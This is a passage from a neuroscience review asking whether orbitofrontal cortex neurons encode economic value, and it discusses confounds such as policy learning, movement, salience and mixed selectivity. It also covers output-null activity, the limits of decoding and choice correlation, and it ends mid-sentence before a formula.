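In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) take the argument about policy much further, suggesting that in many experiments the brain may not calculate economic values at all. One of their examples is the actor-critic model, a learning algorithm that some researchers think the basal ganglia (the striatum and connected structures) carry out. The critic learns how much reward to expect in a given situation, and the actor learns which action to take. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

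Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Partway through learning, the actor's tendencies to choose them might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. These tendencies have a correlation of 0.67 with the amounts of juice, so we could easily mistake a neuron that tracked them for a value neuron. Yet the last two actions have very different tendencies despite being worth the same. With more training the tendencies may become 0, 0, 1 and 0, from which nobody could recover the values.

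The results of Shin and colleagues are compatible with an actor-critic model, since the critic would produce a signal similar to the one they found for the sum, and the actor a signal similar to the one they found for the difference.

Hayden and Niv also cite behavioural evidence for policy learning. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to pick the punishing one, although it had worse outcomes. This would make sense if they had learned which option to pick in each pair, but also if they had learned each option's value only relative to the other in its pair.

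### Movement

Expecting a reward changes how an animal moves, and signals related to movement are nearly everywhere in the brain. Experimenters usually control for the movement an animal uses to report its choice, but animals also make many movements that the task doesn't require.

Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, studied these movements in mice. A tone told the mouse whether to lick left or right for water, and the mouse had to wait 1.2 seconds before licking. High-speed cameras filmed its face and paws while electrodes recorded more than 50,000 neurons. The researchers then tried to predict the choice from the video alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.51 before the tone and averaged 0.66 from the midpoint of the tone to the signal to lick. During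 that later period, some mice were already moving their jaws or swinging a paw in ways that predicted their choice. These movements differed between mice and could change from day to day in the same mouse.

To separate choice from movements the task did not require, Wang and colleagues used the trials on which the choice predicted from the video was wrong. If a mouse moves as it usually does before licking left but then licks right, a neuron that follows movement should fire as it does on left trials, and a neuron that follows choice should fire as it does on right trials. In the part of the motor cortex that controls directional licking, neurons that followed choice outnumbered those that followed movement by 4.8 to 1. In the medulla, a part of the brainstem that controls the muscles of the face, the ratio was 1.2 to 1.

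How well any such control works depends on how well the experimenters measure movement. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of predicting neural activity from the same video. A neural network that used the whole image explained, on average, more than four times as much of the variation in firing as the simplest method, which tracked the nose, tongue and jaw. A researcher who tracked only those three points and subtracted their effects would therefore leave most of the predictable movement signal in the data. Even the best of the three methods can miss movements out of the camera's view, such as those of the hind legs.

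These mice chose between licks for water, and the experiment did not vary how good the reward was. Experimenters could use the same method for value by predicting the value of the offer from video and then examining the trials on which the prediction was wrong. Subtracting movement is harder to interpret. If a mouse licks faster because it expects a better reward, removing everything that licking can predict will also remove some of the real value signal. Decoding value after the subtraction is therefore good evidence for value coding, but failing to decode it is only weak evidence against it.

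### Salience and attention

An important event attracts attention whether it is good or bad, a property called salience. In an experiment with only rewards, a larger reward is both more valuable and more salient, so a neuron that responds to salience will seem to respond to value.

Experimenters can separate value from salience by including unpleasant outcomes. Suppose a large drop of juice has a value of 2, a small drop 1, a weak puff of air to the face −1 and a strong puff −2. If salience depends only on the size of these numbers, regardless of sign, it is 2, 1, 1 and 2. Value and salience are then identical on the juice trials, but their correlation across all four outcomes is zero. A value neuron should respond most to the large drop and least to the strong puff, while a salience neuron should respond equally to both. In practice, rare or surprising events also attract attention, and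 the experimenters would need the animal's choices to find out how bad a puff of air is compared with juice.

Salience and arousal are a greater problem for some value signals than for others. A monkey that is about to receive a very good offer is likely to be more alert, and this arousal could account for a cell that seems to encode chosen value. Arousal cannot easily account for an offer value cell, which follows the value of only one juice, because a good offer of either juice should make the monkey more alert. Attention to one juice could still produce a signal like an offer value cell's. Gaze affects value signals in the OFC, but a monkey can also attend to something without looking at it, and Hayden and Niv point out that experimenters cannot control for this.

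Hayden and Niv also note that experimenters can change people's preferences by directing their attention to an item, and that activity in the OFC changes as well. In their view, the item is worth as much as before, so a true value signal should have stayed the same. This objection depends on what value means. If subjective value is whatever a person's choices reveal, then changing the choices changes the value, and a value signal should change too. Hayden and Niv recognise this difficulty, which arises because there is no measure of value apart from behaviour.

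### Varying one kind of reward

The simplest way to vary value is to change one property of the reward, usually its amount or its probability. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that experiments that do this find too many value neurons. A neuron that responds more to four drops of juice than to two may instead encode the amount of liquid, the number of symbols on the screen, or how long the animal will spend drinking. Zhou and colleagues think this permissive standard helps explain reports of value coding all over the brain, even in the cerebellum.

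Adding a second kind of juice makes the test stricter. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and three drops of B, a neuron that encodes value should respond equally to the two offers, while one that encodes volume should respond very differently. Zhou and colleagues consider even a test that varies both juice type and volume weak, because single neurons are noisy and an animal trained for a long time on the same few juices may come to represent each outcome in a special way.

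With few outcomes, a neuron can also seem to follow value when it only distinguishes one outcome from another. If neurons responded to each of three outcomes with an arbitrary strength, a third of them would respond in order of value, either rising or falling, by chance. The share would be one in twelve with four outcomes and about one in 360 with six. A decoder can work even when responses don't follow the order of value. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, Rich and Wallis trained decoders on activity in the OFC to tell apart four amounts of juice, each paired with two pictures. The decoders' success shows that the activity differs between the four outcomes, which would also be true if the neurons encoded the outcomes' identities.

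The OFC encodes identities of this kind. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats smelled odours in fixed sequences, and some of the odours signalled a reward. The researchers first found the pattern of activity that best separated rewarded from unrewarded trials. When they set this pattern aside, they could still tell from the remaining activity where the rat was in the sequence. In a second task, two sequences shared some odours and had the same rewards at each position. OFC neurons still distinguished between the sequences when both the odour and its value were identical. The OFC therefore encodes both value and position in the task, and researchers could mistake one for the other in an experiment where each position has its own value.

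Hayden and Niv propose a test based on addition. If neurons encode value, two pictures that each predict 0.05 ml of juice should, when first shown together, produce the same activity as a single picture that predicts 0.10 ml. A code for identity would fail this test, because the animal has never seen the combination. But a neuron that encodes the total volume of juice would also pass. The test would be more convincing with offers that combine different juices, whose relative values are known only from the animal's choices.

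Researchers who think that the OFC encodes value can cite *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* (2019), in which monkeys chose between offers that varied in juice type, amount and the cost of the action needed to obtain the juice. When the offers appeared, the monkeys did not yet know where they would have to look to indicate their choice, so they could not plan the eye movement. A population of offer value cells in the OFC reflected all three properties together. Before the targets for the eye movement appeared, activity in the OFC also indicated which offer the monkey would choose.

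A code for volume or a plan for a particular movement would not easily explain these results. The results are weaker evidence against a policy for choosing between goods, such as a tendency to take juice A, because that tendency would also depend on type, amount and cost. Offer value cells are better evidence against such a policy, because a tendency to choose one juice would weaken as the alternative improved, and the cells' responses should not. Hayden and Niv reply that value signals often do depend on the alternatives. In an early study of the OFC, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv interpret this as a code for preference, but the neurons could instead encode value and adapt to the range of values on offer.

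### Controls for a value-decoding experiment

No single experiment has to include every control, but a convincing claim that neural activity encodes value would need most of the following:

- The offers vary at random from trial to trial. If values must change slowly, as in learning, the researchers compare each neuron with values from other sessions or with artificial data that drift in the same way, and check how often their test gives false positives.
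- The offers differ in at least two or three ways, such as flavour, amount and effort, and the animal's own choices in the same session determine their relative values.
- The decoder works on new goods as well as new offers. After training on apple juice alone, it should place a drop of grape juice where the monkey's choices place it.
- Some trials have the same choice probability but different values, as in the example with 8 against 2 and 4 against 1.
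- Some outcomes are unpleasant, so that value and salience come apart.
- Cameras film as much of the body as possible, and the researchers report how well they can decode value both before and after removing what movement can predict.
- The experimenters change the animal's preferences without changing the display, for example by letting it drink one of the juices beforehand. The decoded value of that juice should then fall by about as much as the choices imply.

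## What follows when single neurons carry value mixed with other variables?

A neuron can pass all of these tests and still carry variables other than value. For example, its firing rate may also depend on which side the animal will choose or where the animal is looking. This mixing makes decoding weaker evidence that the brain uses value, because other neurons may combine the same activity so that the value signal cancels out and the other variables remain.

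### Pure and mixed selectivity

Let V be the value of an offer and C the side the animal chooses, with C = 1 for right and C = −1 for left. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, distinguish three ways in which a neuron can respond to two variables like these:

| Selectivity | Example of a firing rate | Effect of one more unit of value |
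|---|---|---|
| Pure | 10 + 2V | 2 more spikes per second |
| Linear mixed | 10 + 2V + 3C | 2 more, whichever side the animal chooses |
| Nonlinear mixed | 10 + 2VC | 2 more before a right choice, 2 fewer before a left choice |

The labels depend on which variables the experimenter starts from. Onken and colleagues point out that subjective value is itself a nonlinear mixture, roughly

V = ρ q p^α e^(−t/τ),

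where q is the amount of juice, p the probability of getting it and t the delay. The other symbols describe how much the animal likes the juice (ρ), its attitude to risk (α) and its patience (τ). A neuron that encodes only V has pure selectivity for value, but nonlinear mixed selectivity for amount, probability and delay.

A population of mixed neurons may or may not fall into categories of cells. Suppose each neuron encodes a × (offer value A) + b × (offer value B), and we plot a against b with one point per neuron. The code is categorical if the points form a few clusters and non-categorical if they spread out evenly. For example, if half of the neurons encode the sum of the two values and the other half encode the difference, there are two distinct categories even though every neuron is mixed.

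### Two neurons and two readouts

Suppose that a region contains only two neurons, with firing rates

r₁ = V + C and r₂ = V − C.

Both mix value with the chosen side, as four trials show:

| V | C | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ + r₂ | r₁ − r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 |

An observer who adds the two rates gets 2V, so a decoder with weights of ½ and ½ recovers value without error. A downstream cell also adds up its inputs, but with its own weights. If neuron 1 excites the cell and neuron 2 inhibits it equally strongly, the weights are 1 and −1, and the cell receives r₁ − r₂ = 2C. Value cancels out, so it has no effect on this cell even though it can be decoded perfectly from the region.

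For any weights w₁ and w₂, the cell's input is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ = (w₁ + w₂)V + (w₁ − w₂)C.

Each pair of firing rates is a point on a plane. Changes in value move the point along (1, 1), and changes in choice move it at right angles to that, along (1, −1). A downstream cell responds only to movement along the direction of its weights, so it ignores value if its weights are equal and opposite, ignores choice if they are equal, and otherwise receives a mixture of the two.

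A cell that receives a weighted sum of N neurons' activity is unaffected by changes along N − 1 independent directions. If its weights were unrelated to value, the cosine of the angle between them and the value direction would typically be about 1/√N. With 100 neurons, the cell would receive about a tenth of the value signal it would with ideal weights. But a real brain region sends its output to many cells with different weights, and a signal that doesn't affect one may drive another. The example therefore shows that decodable value can go unused, but not that this is common.

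A cell with weights of 1 and 1 would receive 2V from the same two neurons. This is multiplexing, in which one population carries several variables and different readouts extract different ones. A population can also multiplex over time, carrying value in one pattern of activity early in a trial and another later.

### Output-null activity in the motor cortex

The idea that activity can cancel at the readout comes from research on movement. Neurons in the motor cortex are active well before a movement begins, while the muscles stay still. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) proposed that this activity cancels out in the combined signal to the muscles. The usual explanation had been that it is too weak to cross a threshold. They recorded from monkeys that could see where to reach but had to wait for a cue, and found that changes in firing rates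 during the wait largely cancelled out in the combined signal.

Kaufman and colleagues call such patterns output-null and call patterns that affect the muscles output-potent. In the two-neuron example, value is output-null and choice is output-potent for the cell with weights of 1 and −1. They found evidence of the same mechanism between the dorsal premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex, which largely explained why preparatory activity is weaker by the time it reaches the primary motor cortex.

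They estimated the readout from recordings because nobody could measure all the synapses involved. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary with the same title, objected that the model seems to contradict some earlier results. A brain-machine interface makes this estimate unnecessary, because the experimenter decides how the recorded neurons move a cursor and so knows exactly which patterns have the same effect. *Constraints on neural redundancy* used this method and found that activity recorded under one mapping from neurons to cursor predicted the output-null activity under another well. The paper also notes that many patterns can produce the same output even when an observer can decode a variable perfectly.

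According to the review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), output-null activity does not drive movement directly but is essential to the computation that produces it. The same could be true of value. Suppose that the two neurons first both fire at rate V, and their effects cancel at the downstream cell. If connections within the region then silence neuron 2, the cell receives V. An experimenter who tested only the earlier moment would wrongly conclude that the value signal had no use.

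Researchers have since looked for output-null activity beyond the motor cortex. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* divided activity across the mouse brain into directions that resembled activity in the nuclei that drive licking, and directions at right angles to them. The OFC is harder to study this way because it has no output as easy to measure as tongue movement or muscle activity.

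### Separate directions for value and choice

*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) found neurons in the OFC of two monkeys that each carried more than one variable. On each trial, a monkey saw an offer of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. It could accept by keeping its eyes on a point for several seconds, or refuse by looking away. The researchers recorded 410 units and measured how each one's firing depended on the size of the offer, the choice, and the reward the monkey could expect given its choice.

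The direction of a variable is the list of all the units' regression coefficients for it. In the two-neuron example, the direction is (1, 1) for value and (1, −1) for choice. Single units often encoded two or three of the variables, at about the rate expected if coefficients were assigned to units at random. But the directions were at most weakly correlated. A weighted sum of activity along the offer direction distinguished large offers from small ones but hardly differed between accepting and refusing, while a sum along the choice direction did the reverse.

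The directions also held steady for part of the trial and then changed abruptly. The neurons encoded the size of the offer along one direction for about half a second, while the offer was visible, and along a very different one for about the next three seconds. A downstream cell with weights suited to the early direction would therefore respond to the offer when it appeared but barely respond to the same information later. Just before the next trial began, information about the previous choice moved to another direction.

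Kimmel and colleagues conclude that downstream cells could read each variable through synapses whose weights stay fixed during a trial, but they did not record any such cells. They found no choice correlations in single units, and their choice signal appeared only after the monkeys had made most of their refusals, so it probably reflected decisions the monkeys had already made. The offer signal appeared early enough to influence the decision, but the experiment did not test whether it did.

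### Do cells in the OFC form categories?

Kimmel and colleagues found no specialised cells, whereas Onken and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that the OFC has a categorical code. They used recordings of 1,008 neurons from two monkeys choosing between juices. For each neuron and time window, they listed the average firing rate for every combination of offer and choice, usually nine or ten numbers. They scaled each list so that only its shape mattered, then used an algorithm to group similar lists without giving it any information about value.

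They also made a second grouping, by assigning each list to whichever of a few candidate variables it resembled most. They compared the two groupings, U and W, using the adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I(U, W) − E[I]) / (max[H(U), H(W)] − E[I]).

I and H again stand for mutual information and entropy, and E[I] is the mutual information expected by chance. The result is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

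The algorithm found clear clusters, which disappeared when the researchers shuffled the firing rates among neurons. The best-matching set of four variables was offer value A, offer value B, chosen value and chosen juice, as in the original work on this region. In another test, the angle between a neuron's responses and those of its most similar neighbours was about a third of that expected in a random population. Clusters would produce this result, but so would responses that varied mainly along a few directions without forming separate groups.

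The evidence that neurons fall into categories is stronger than the evidence for these four categories in particular. Apart from a peak at two clusters, which is an artefact of their method, Onken and colleagues found the best agreement with only two variables, the value of juice A when chosen and the value of juice B when chosen. They attribute this to a measure that favours few groups and to the strong correlations between variables in the task.

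Other experiments also disagree about whether neurons fall into distinct categories. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, found nine clusters of neurons in the OFC of rats. Blanchard, Piantadosi and Hayden (2018), in *Robust mixture modeling reveals category-free selectivity in reward region neuronal ensembles*, found no such categories in monkeys choosing between two gambles. The gambles differed in their stakes and in whether the monkey would learn the outcome early, and the neurons' responses did not cluster around either feature.

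Onken and colleagues reply that the neurons may have belonged to categories that this analysis could not detect. For example, one group of cells might encode the stakes of the early-outcome gamble and another the stakes of the late-outcome gamble. Each cell would then respond to both the stakes and the timing of the outcome, so it would look mixed even though the cells form two distinct groups. This is a fair objection to looking for categories along axes chosen in advance, but it doesn't show that such groups existed in Blanchard and colleagues' data.

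A broader survey suggests that cortical neurons rarely form distinct categories. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 cortical regions in the International Brain Laboratory's recordings. They found clusters of cells within a region only in the primary sensory areas, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. But the mice always worked for the same amount of water, so the survey cannot show whether value cells form categories when the reward varies.

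### Cortical layers without one variable per cell

Many models of the decision circuit assume the categorical view, with separate groups of cells carrying the offers and the outcome. Livi and colleagues tested whether their own conclusions depended on this view. In an earlier analysis of the same mice, they had assigned each neuron to a single variable and found that cells closer to the surface of the OFC (layer 2/3) mostly encoded the values of the two juices, while deeper cells (layer 5) mostly encoded the chosen side and the value of the offer on each side.

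The new analysis used lasso regression, which penalizes each coefficient in proportion to its size. A variable stays in a neuron's model only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Of 2,708 task-related neurons, 48% encoded one variable, 17% two, 14% three and 21% four or more.

These numbers are only a rough guide to how much mixing there is. A neuron counted as encoding two variables even if it encoded one before the choice and the other afterwards, so it need not have mixed them at any one moment. Correlations between the task variables may also make a neuron that encodes only one variable appear to encode several. Livi and colleagues warn against reading much into the distribution.

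The two layers still differed. A classifier that used only the neurons' coefficients distinguished them with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The signals also appeared in the same order as before. The values of the juices appeared first in layer 2/3, the values of the left and right offers appeared later in layer 5, and the chosen side appeared in layer 5 before layer 2/3. Two ways of measuring this last delay gave 48 and 266 milliseconds, so its length is much less certain than which layer came first.

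The result increases confidence in the analysis method, but it isn't an independent replication, because the recordings are the same. It also suggests that the category dispute matters less for models of the circuit than it once seemed. Livi and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 conference poster, coauthored by Padoa-Schioppa, that reported mostly mixed neurons in the OFC and categories for only some combinations of variables.

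Whether neurons fall into separate categories matters to the brain's use of value mainly because it affects how easily a downstream cell can select the value signal. If value has its own group of cells, the downstream cell only has to connect to that group, whereas if every cell is mixed, it needs suitable weights on many inputs. In both cases, we cannot tell from the code alone which connections exist.

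### Attributes that the animal looks at

A different kind of mixing arises when an option has several attributes. Perkins and Rich had two monkeys choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. Each option had one coloured bar for its sweetness and one for its probability, so the researchers could tell which attribute the monkeys were examining from where they looked. A bar's colour determined whether taller or shorter was better.

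The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, followed opposite rules. They did no worse when the rules differed only between the sweetness and the probability of the same option. This suggests that they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Their choices also fitted a model that adds the attributes better than one that multiplies them. With addition, the order of the steps does not affect the answer:

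(S₁ + P₁) − (S₂ + P₂) = (S₁ − S₂) + (P₁ − P₂),

where S and P are the values of sweetness and probability for options 1 and 2. The brain can value each option and compare the totals, or compare each attribute and add the results.

Recordings from 322 OFC neurons supported the idea that monkeys compare options one attribute at a time. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a bar, neurons tended to fire more if that attribute was good and less if the same attribute of the other option was good. When the monkey then looked across at the matching bar, the signs reversed. Responses after each glance did not appear to combine the two attributes of an option. When Perkins and Rich ignored gaze, 20 to 30% of neurons encoded a single attribute at any time during the choice. About 10% encoded both attributes of the chosen option, and almost none encoded both attributes of the rejected one.

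Decoding total value would not have revealed whether single neurons combine sweetness and probability or encode them separately. Suppose that sweetness and probability vary independently and contribute equally to total value, T = S + P. A neuron that encodes only sweetness still has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with T. If other neurons encode only probability, a linear decoder can give both groups the same weight and recover T exactly, even for new combinations of sweetness and probability. The experimenter would conclude that the region encodes the option's integrated value, even though the two attributes were combined only in the decoder.

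Researchers would miss the mistake even if they defined value as the product of concentration and probability. With the five concentrations and five probabilities in this experiment, a weighted sum of the two accounts for about 94% of the variance in their product, and neural noise would easily hide the remaining 6%. To show that neurons integrate the attributes, researchers need to find single neurons that respond to both and check how the effects combine.

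Perkins and Rich suggest that this problem affects earlier work. In one study, monkeys saw options one at a time, and OFC neurons were reported to encode the difference between the options' total values. The neurons may instead have encoded differences between the options' attributes, which correlate with differences in total value. In the new experiment, signs of integration appeared only late and only for the chosen option, so they may reflect the reward the monkey expected from its choice rather than an input to the decision.

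Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, argues from the results that the brain compares options before it values them, the reverse of the standard account. Comparing first may be easier for the brain, but Hayden acknowledges that nobody has identified the step that turns several comparisons into one choice. A downstream cell could perform that step by adding the attribute signals together, in which case total value would exist outside the OFC and depend on signals from it.

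There are several reasons not to generalise too far from Perkins and Rich's results. Before analysing gaze, they subtracted the activity related to the attributes of the chosen and unchosen options, which could have removed part of a steady signal for integrated value. No more than 10% of neurons passed their test for a gaze-related signal at any moment. The separate bars in their task also make it easy to compare one attribute at a time. In other experiments, some neurons did combine attributes, both in the OFC and in the amygdala recordings of Grabenhorst and colleagues. Perkins and Rich note that integrated values may be necessary when the options have no attributes in common, such as a holiday and a car.

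### Why mixing helps flexible readout

Mixing makes recordings harder to interpret, but it has an advantage for the brain. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that nonlinear mixed selectivity lets simple readouts produce very many different responses. Highly specialised cells prevent a linear readout from producing many responses that depend on several variables at once.

For example, suppose that an animal should approach a high-value odour and avoid a low-value one, except that a tone reverses the rule. Let V be 1 for high value and −1 for low, and let K be 1 without the tone and −1 with it. The animal should approach when V and K are equal. If one neuron encodes V and another encodes K, a downstream cell receives

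w₁V + w₂K + b,

where b is a constant, and this must be positive when V and K are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the two cases in which they are equal gives 2b, so b must be positive. Adding the two cases in which they differ also gives 2b, so b must be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions.

If neurons mix value V linearly with another variable K, as in V + K and V − K, any weighted sum of their activity is still a weighted sum of V and K, so it cannot produce the product VK. A single neuron that encodes VK provides the product directly. The expected reward in Kimmel and colleagues' experiment is such a product, since it equals the size of the offer if the monkey accepts and zero if it refuses.

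The advantage of nonlinear mixing grows quickly with the number of variables. With two binary variables, there are 16 possible rules for when to respond, and a linear readout of pure cells can implement 14 of them. With three variables it can implement 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536. A linear readout can implement every rule if there are enough nonlinear mixed neurons to give each combination of values its own independent pattern of activity.

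This flexibility also makes successful decoding less informative. If a downstream cell could learn any rule from the activity, an experimenter's decoder could too, so it could separate high-value from low-value offers just as it could separate two arbitrary sets of offers. Testing the decoder on combinations of variables left out of its training helps, because it should still work if the value signal keeps the same direction across contexts, but should fail if it learned an arbitrary grouping.

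### Perturbing a mixed population

Mixing also complicates experiments that change neural activity, because most methods affect all the variables in a region together. In the two-neuron example, the downstream cell with weights of 1 and −1 never receives value, yet several interventions change its input:

| Intervention | Input to the cell |
|---|---|
| None | 2C |
| Silence both neurons | 0 |
| Silence neuron 1 only | C − V |
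| Halve both firing rates | C |
| Add s spikes per second to both | 2C |
| Add s spikes per second to neuron 1 only | 2C + s |

Suppose that the cell directs the animal's movement, and that the region only relays a choice made elsewhere by comparing values. Silencing both neurons removes the choice signal, so the animal's actions stop following value. The animal needed the region for its choice signal, but an experimenter who had decoded value from the region might conclude that the animal needed the value signal to choose.

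Partial silencing can be even more misleading. With neuron 1 silenced, value no longer cancels, and the cell receives a value signal that it never receives in the intact brain. A negative input means left, so better offers would push the animal to the left. This causal effect of value on behaviour would be real, but the silencing would have created it.

The opposite error is also possible. Adding the same activity to both neurons shifts the decoded value by s but leaves the cell's input unchanged. This is one reason stimulating intermixed cells can have little effect. If another cell used value for learning and had weights of 1 and 1, the same stimulation would affect it strongly.

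An ideal experiment would change activity along the value direction alone and then along the choice direction alone. In the example, the first change would raise both firing rates together, and the second would raise one while lowering the other by the same amount. In a real brain region, experimenters would have to change the activity of many individual cells, each by a different amount. Kimmel and colleagues found no clusters or gradients of similar cells in their recordings, so aiming an electrode or a drug at one part of the OFC would not have isolated value.

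Silencing one cortical layer at a time may partly separate the effects of these variables in mice, because neurons that encode juice values are more common in layer 2/3 and neurons that encode the chosen side are more common in layer 5. Silencing either layer would still change several signals at once, because the layers influence each other and Livi and colleagues found about the same proportion of apparently mixed neurons in both.

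## Can recordings alone show which information is read out?

Recording neural activity is much easier than intervening on it precisely, so researchers have long hoped to tell from recordings alone which signals the brain uses. The simplest approach treats successful decoding as evidence of use. Other approaches also consider the animal's choices, because random fluctuations in a signal should affect behaviour if the brain reads that signal.

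### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, so their notion of representation is close to causal use.

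The dictum has a sensible rationale. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, it must be able to decode them. Linear decoders also seem a fair substitute for the brain's readout, since neurons add up weighted inputs too. Even researchers who accept this argument for linear decoders reject it for powerful nonlinear ones, which can extract information that the brain could not.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are greedy too, because they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1), where columns of cells encode the orientation of lines. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. These are too coarse to resolve the columns, yet decoders can predict orientation from them. Researchers still disagree about why this works. The voxels may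 sample the columns unevenly, or the decoder may rely on a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or on activity caused by the edges of the image. So although V1 does encode orientation, the decoder may be using a signal other than that code.

Decoding accuracy is also a poor way to rank regions. In one fMRI experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, decoders identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from the middle temporal area (MT), although MT specialises in motion and most of its cells encode direction. Decoding can also fail where the information is present. In part of the macaque brain, decoders could not identify faces from fMRI, although single-neuron recordings show a strong code for facial identity there.

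These examples are a bigger problem for fMRI than for recordings of single neurons, because other cells receive the spikes that an electrode picks up, but no neuron receives a voxel's signal as input.

The best defence of linear decoding is that it supports a smaller claim, that a downstream neuron could read the information out directly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call such information explicit, and they take linear decodability as evidence of it. The retina, for example, contains all the visual information that a monkey has about an offer, but not in a format from which one cell could read the offer's value. If a linear decoder can predict value from the OFC, and keeps working for new goods, then the OFC or an earlier stage has probably already combined flavour, amount and thirst.

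Ritchie and colleagues argue that decoding doesn't even show that the brain could use the information, because the decoder may depend on features that no cell could use. This objection is stronger for decoding from voxels than from spikes, since a cell that received the recorded spikes as inputs could weight them as the decoder does. Decoding cannot show that such a cell exists, however.

Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, argue that recordings also leave open what the decoded information is about. They imagine a neuroscientist who trains a decoder to separate living from non-living things and then dies, leaving only unlabelled pictures and brain scans. A colleague sees that the pictures show either small or large things and trains a decoder to separate those. By coincidence, all the living things were small and all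 the non-living things were large, so the two decoders are identical and the data can't show which description is right. A new experiment with large animals would settle this case, but Gessell and colleagues argue that some other category will always fit the new data equally well. In practice, experimenters only need to rule out the plausible alternatives, as the controls for value decoding try to do.

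### Linking a decoder to behaviour

Researchers can strengthen the case by checking whether the decoded information predicts what people do. In an fMRI experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged the shapes of objects. Decoders could recover the shape category from the lateral occipital cortex, a later visual area, when people answered correctly but not when they made a mistake. Early visual areas also contained information about shape, but decoding from them did not differ between correct and incorrect answers. This suggests only the information in the later area guided the answers.

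Ritchie and colleagues consider this kind of result useful but insufficient, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without contributing anything itself. They propose adding a psychological model that explains how behaviour depends on the pattern of activity. In signal detection theory, for example, a person compares noisy evidence with a boundary and takes longer to answer when the evidence is close to it. Carlson and Ritchie tested this in two studies by training a linear decoder to separate object categories and measuring how far each pattern of brain activity lay from the decoder's boundary. People categorised objects faster when the patterns were farther from the boundary.

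The same test would work for value. If a decoder estimates the values of two offers, choices should be slower and less consistent when the estimates are close. Finding this would show that the format of the signal fits the behaviour, which decoding alone cannot show. But if another region received a copy of the signal in the same format, its activity would predict the speed and consistency of choices just as well. Ritchie and colleagues do not think the existing results are enough to establish representation.

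Some links between decoding and behaviour are even less direct. *Neural coding of choice and outcome are modulated by uncertainty in orbitofrontal but not secondary motor cortex* (2025) reports that rats' strategies, such as how often they repeated a rewarded response, predicted how well decoders could recover their choices and outcomes from the OFC, but not from the secondary motor cortex. The link in the OFC might arise because rats that were more engaged in the task had both a different strategy and clearer signals there.

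### Choice correlation

A more direct approach is to compare trials with identical offers. Near its indifference point, a monkey sometimes chooses juice A and sometimes juice B from the same pair of offers, and its neurons' firing rates also vary from trial to trial. If a neuron's firing biases the decision towards A, the monkey should choose A slightly more often when that neuron fires more than usual.

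Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, analyse this relationship for a linear readout. Suppose that the brain bases its choice on a weighted sum of firing rates, with a list of weights w. The choice correlation of neuron k is the correlation between its firing rate and this sum when the offers stay the same:

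C_k = (Σw)_k / √(Σ_kk · wᵀΣw).

Here Σ is the noise covariance, a table of how the neurons' random fluctuations vary together. Its diagonal entry Σ_kk is the variance of neuron k. The numerator, (Σw)_k, is the sum of neuron k's covariances with each neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's weight. The term wᵀΣw is the variance of the weighted sum of all the neurons' responses. A neuron's choice correlation therefore depends on its own weight and on the weights of all the neurons whose noise is correlated with its own.

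Consider two neurons that each have a noise variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5. The table shows their choice correlations under three readouts:

| Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 | Choice correlation of neuron 1 | Choice correlation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With the weights in the top row, the brain ignores neuron 2. Its choice correlation is still 0.5, because (Σw)₂ = 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5 and the denominator is 1. Neuron 2 predicts the choice only because it shares noise with neuron 1. With a weight of −0.5, neuron 2 does affect the choice, but its effect cancels the correlation it gets from neuron 1, so its choice correlation is zero.

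Ignoring neuron 2 may even be the best strategy. Suppose each extra unit of value adds one spike to neuron 1 and half a spike to neuron 2. An experimenter could decode value from neuron 2 and would find that it predicts choices. But the most precise estimate of value gives neuron 1 a weight of 1 and neuron 2 a weight of 0, because neuron 2 adds no information about value beyond what neuron 1 provides.

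When the readout is optimal, the formula becomes much simpler:

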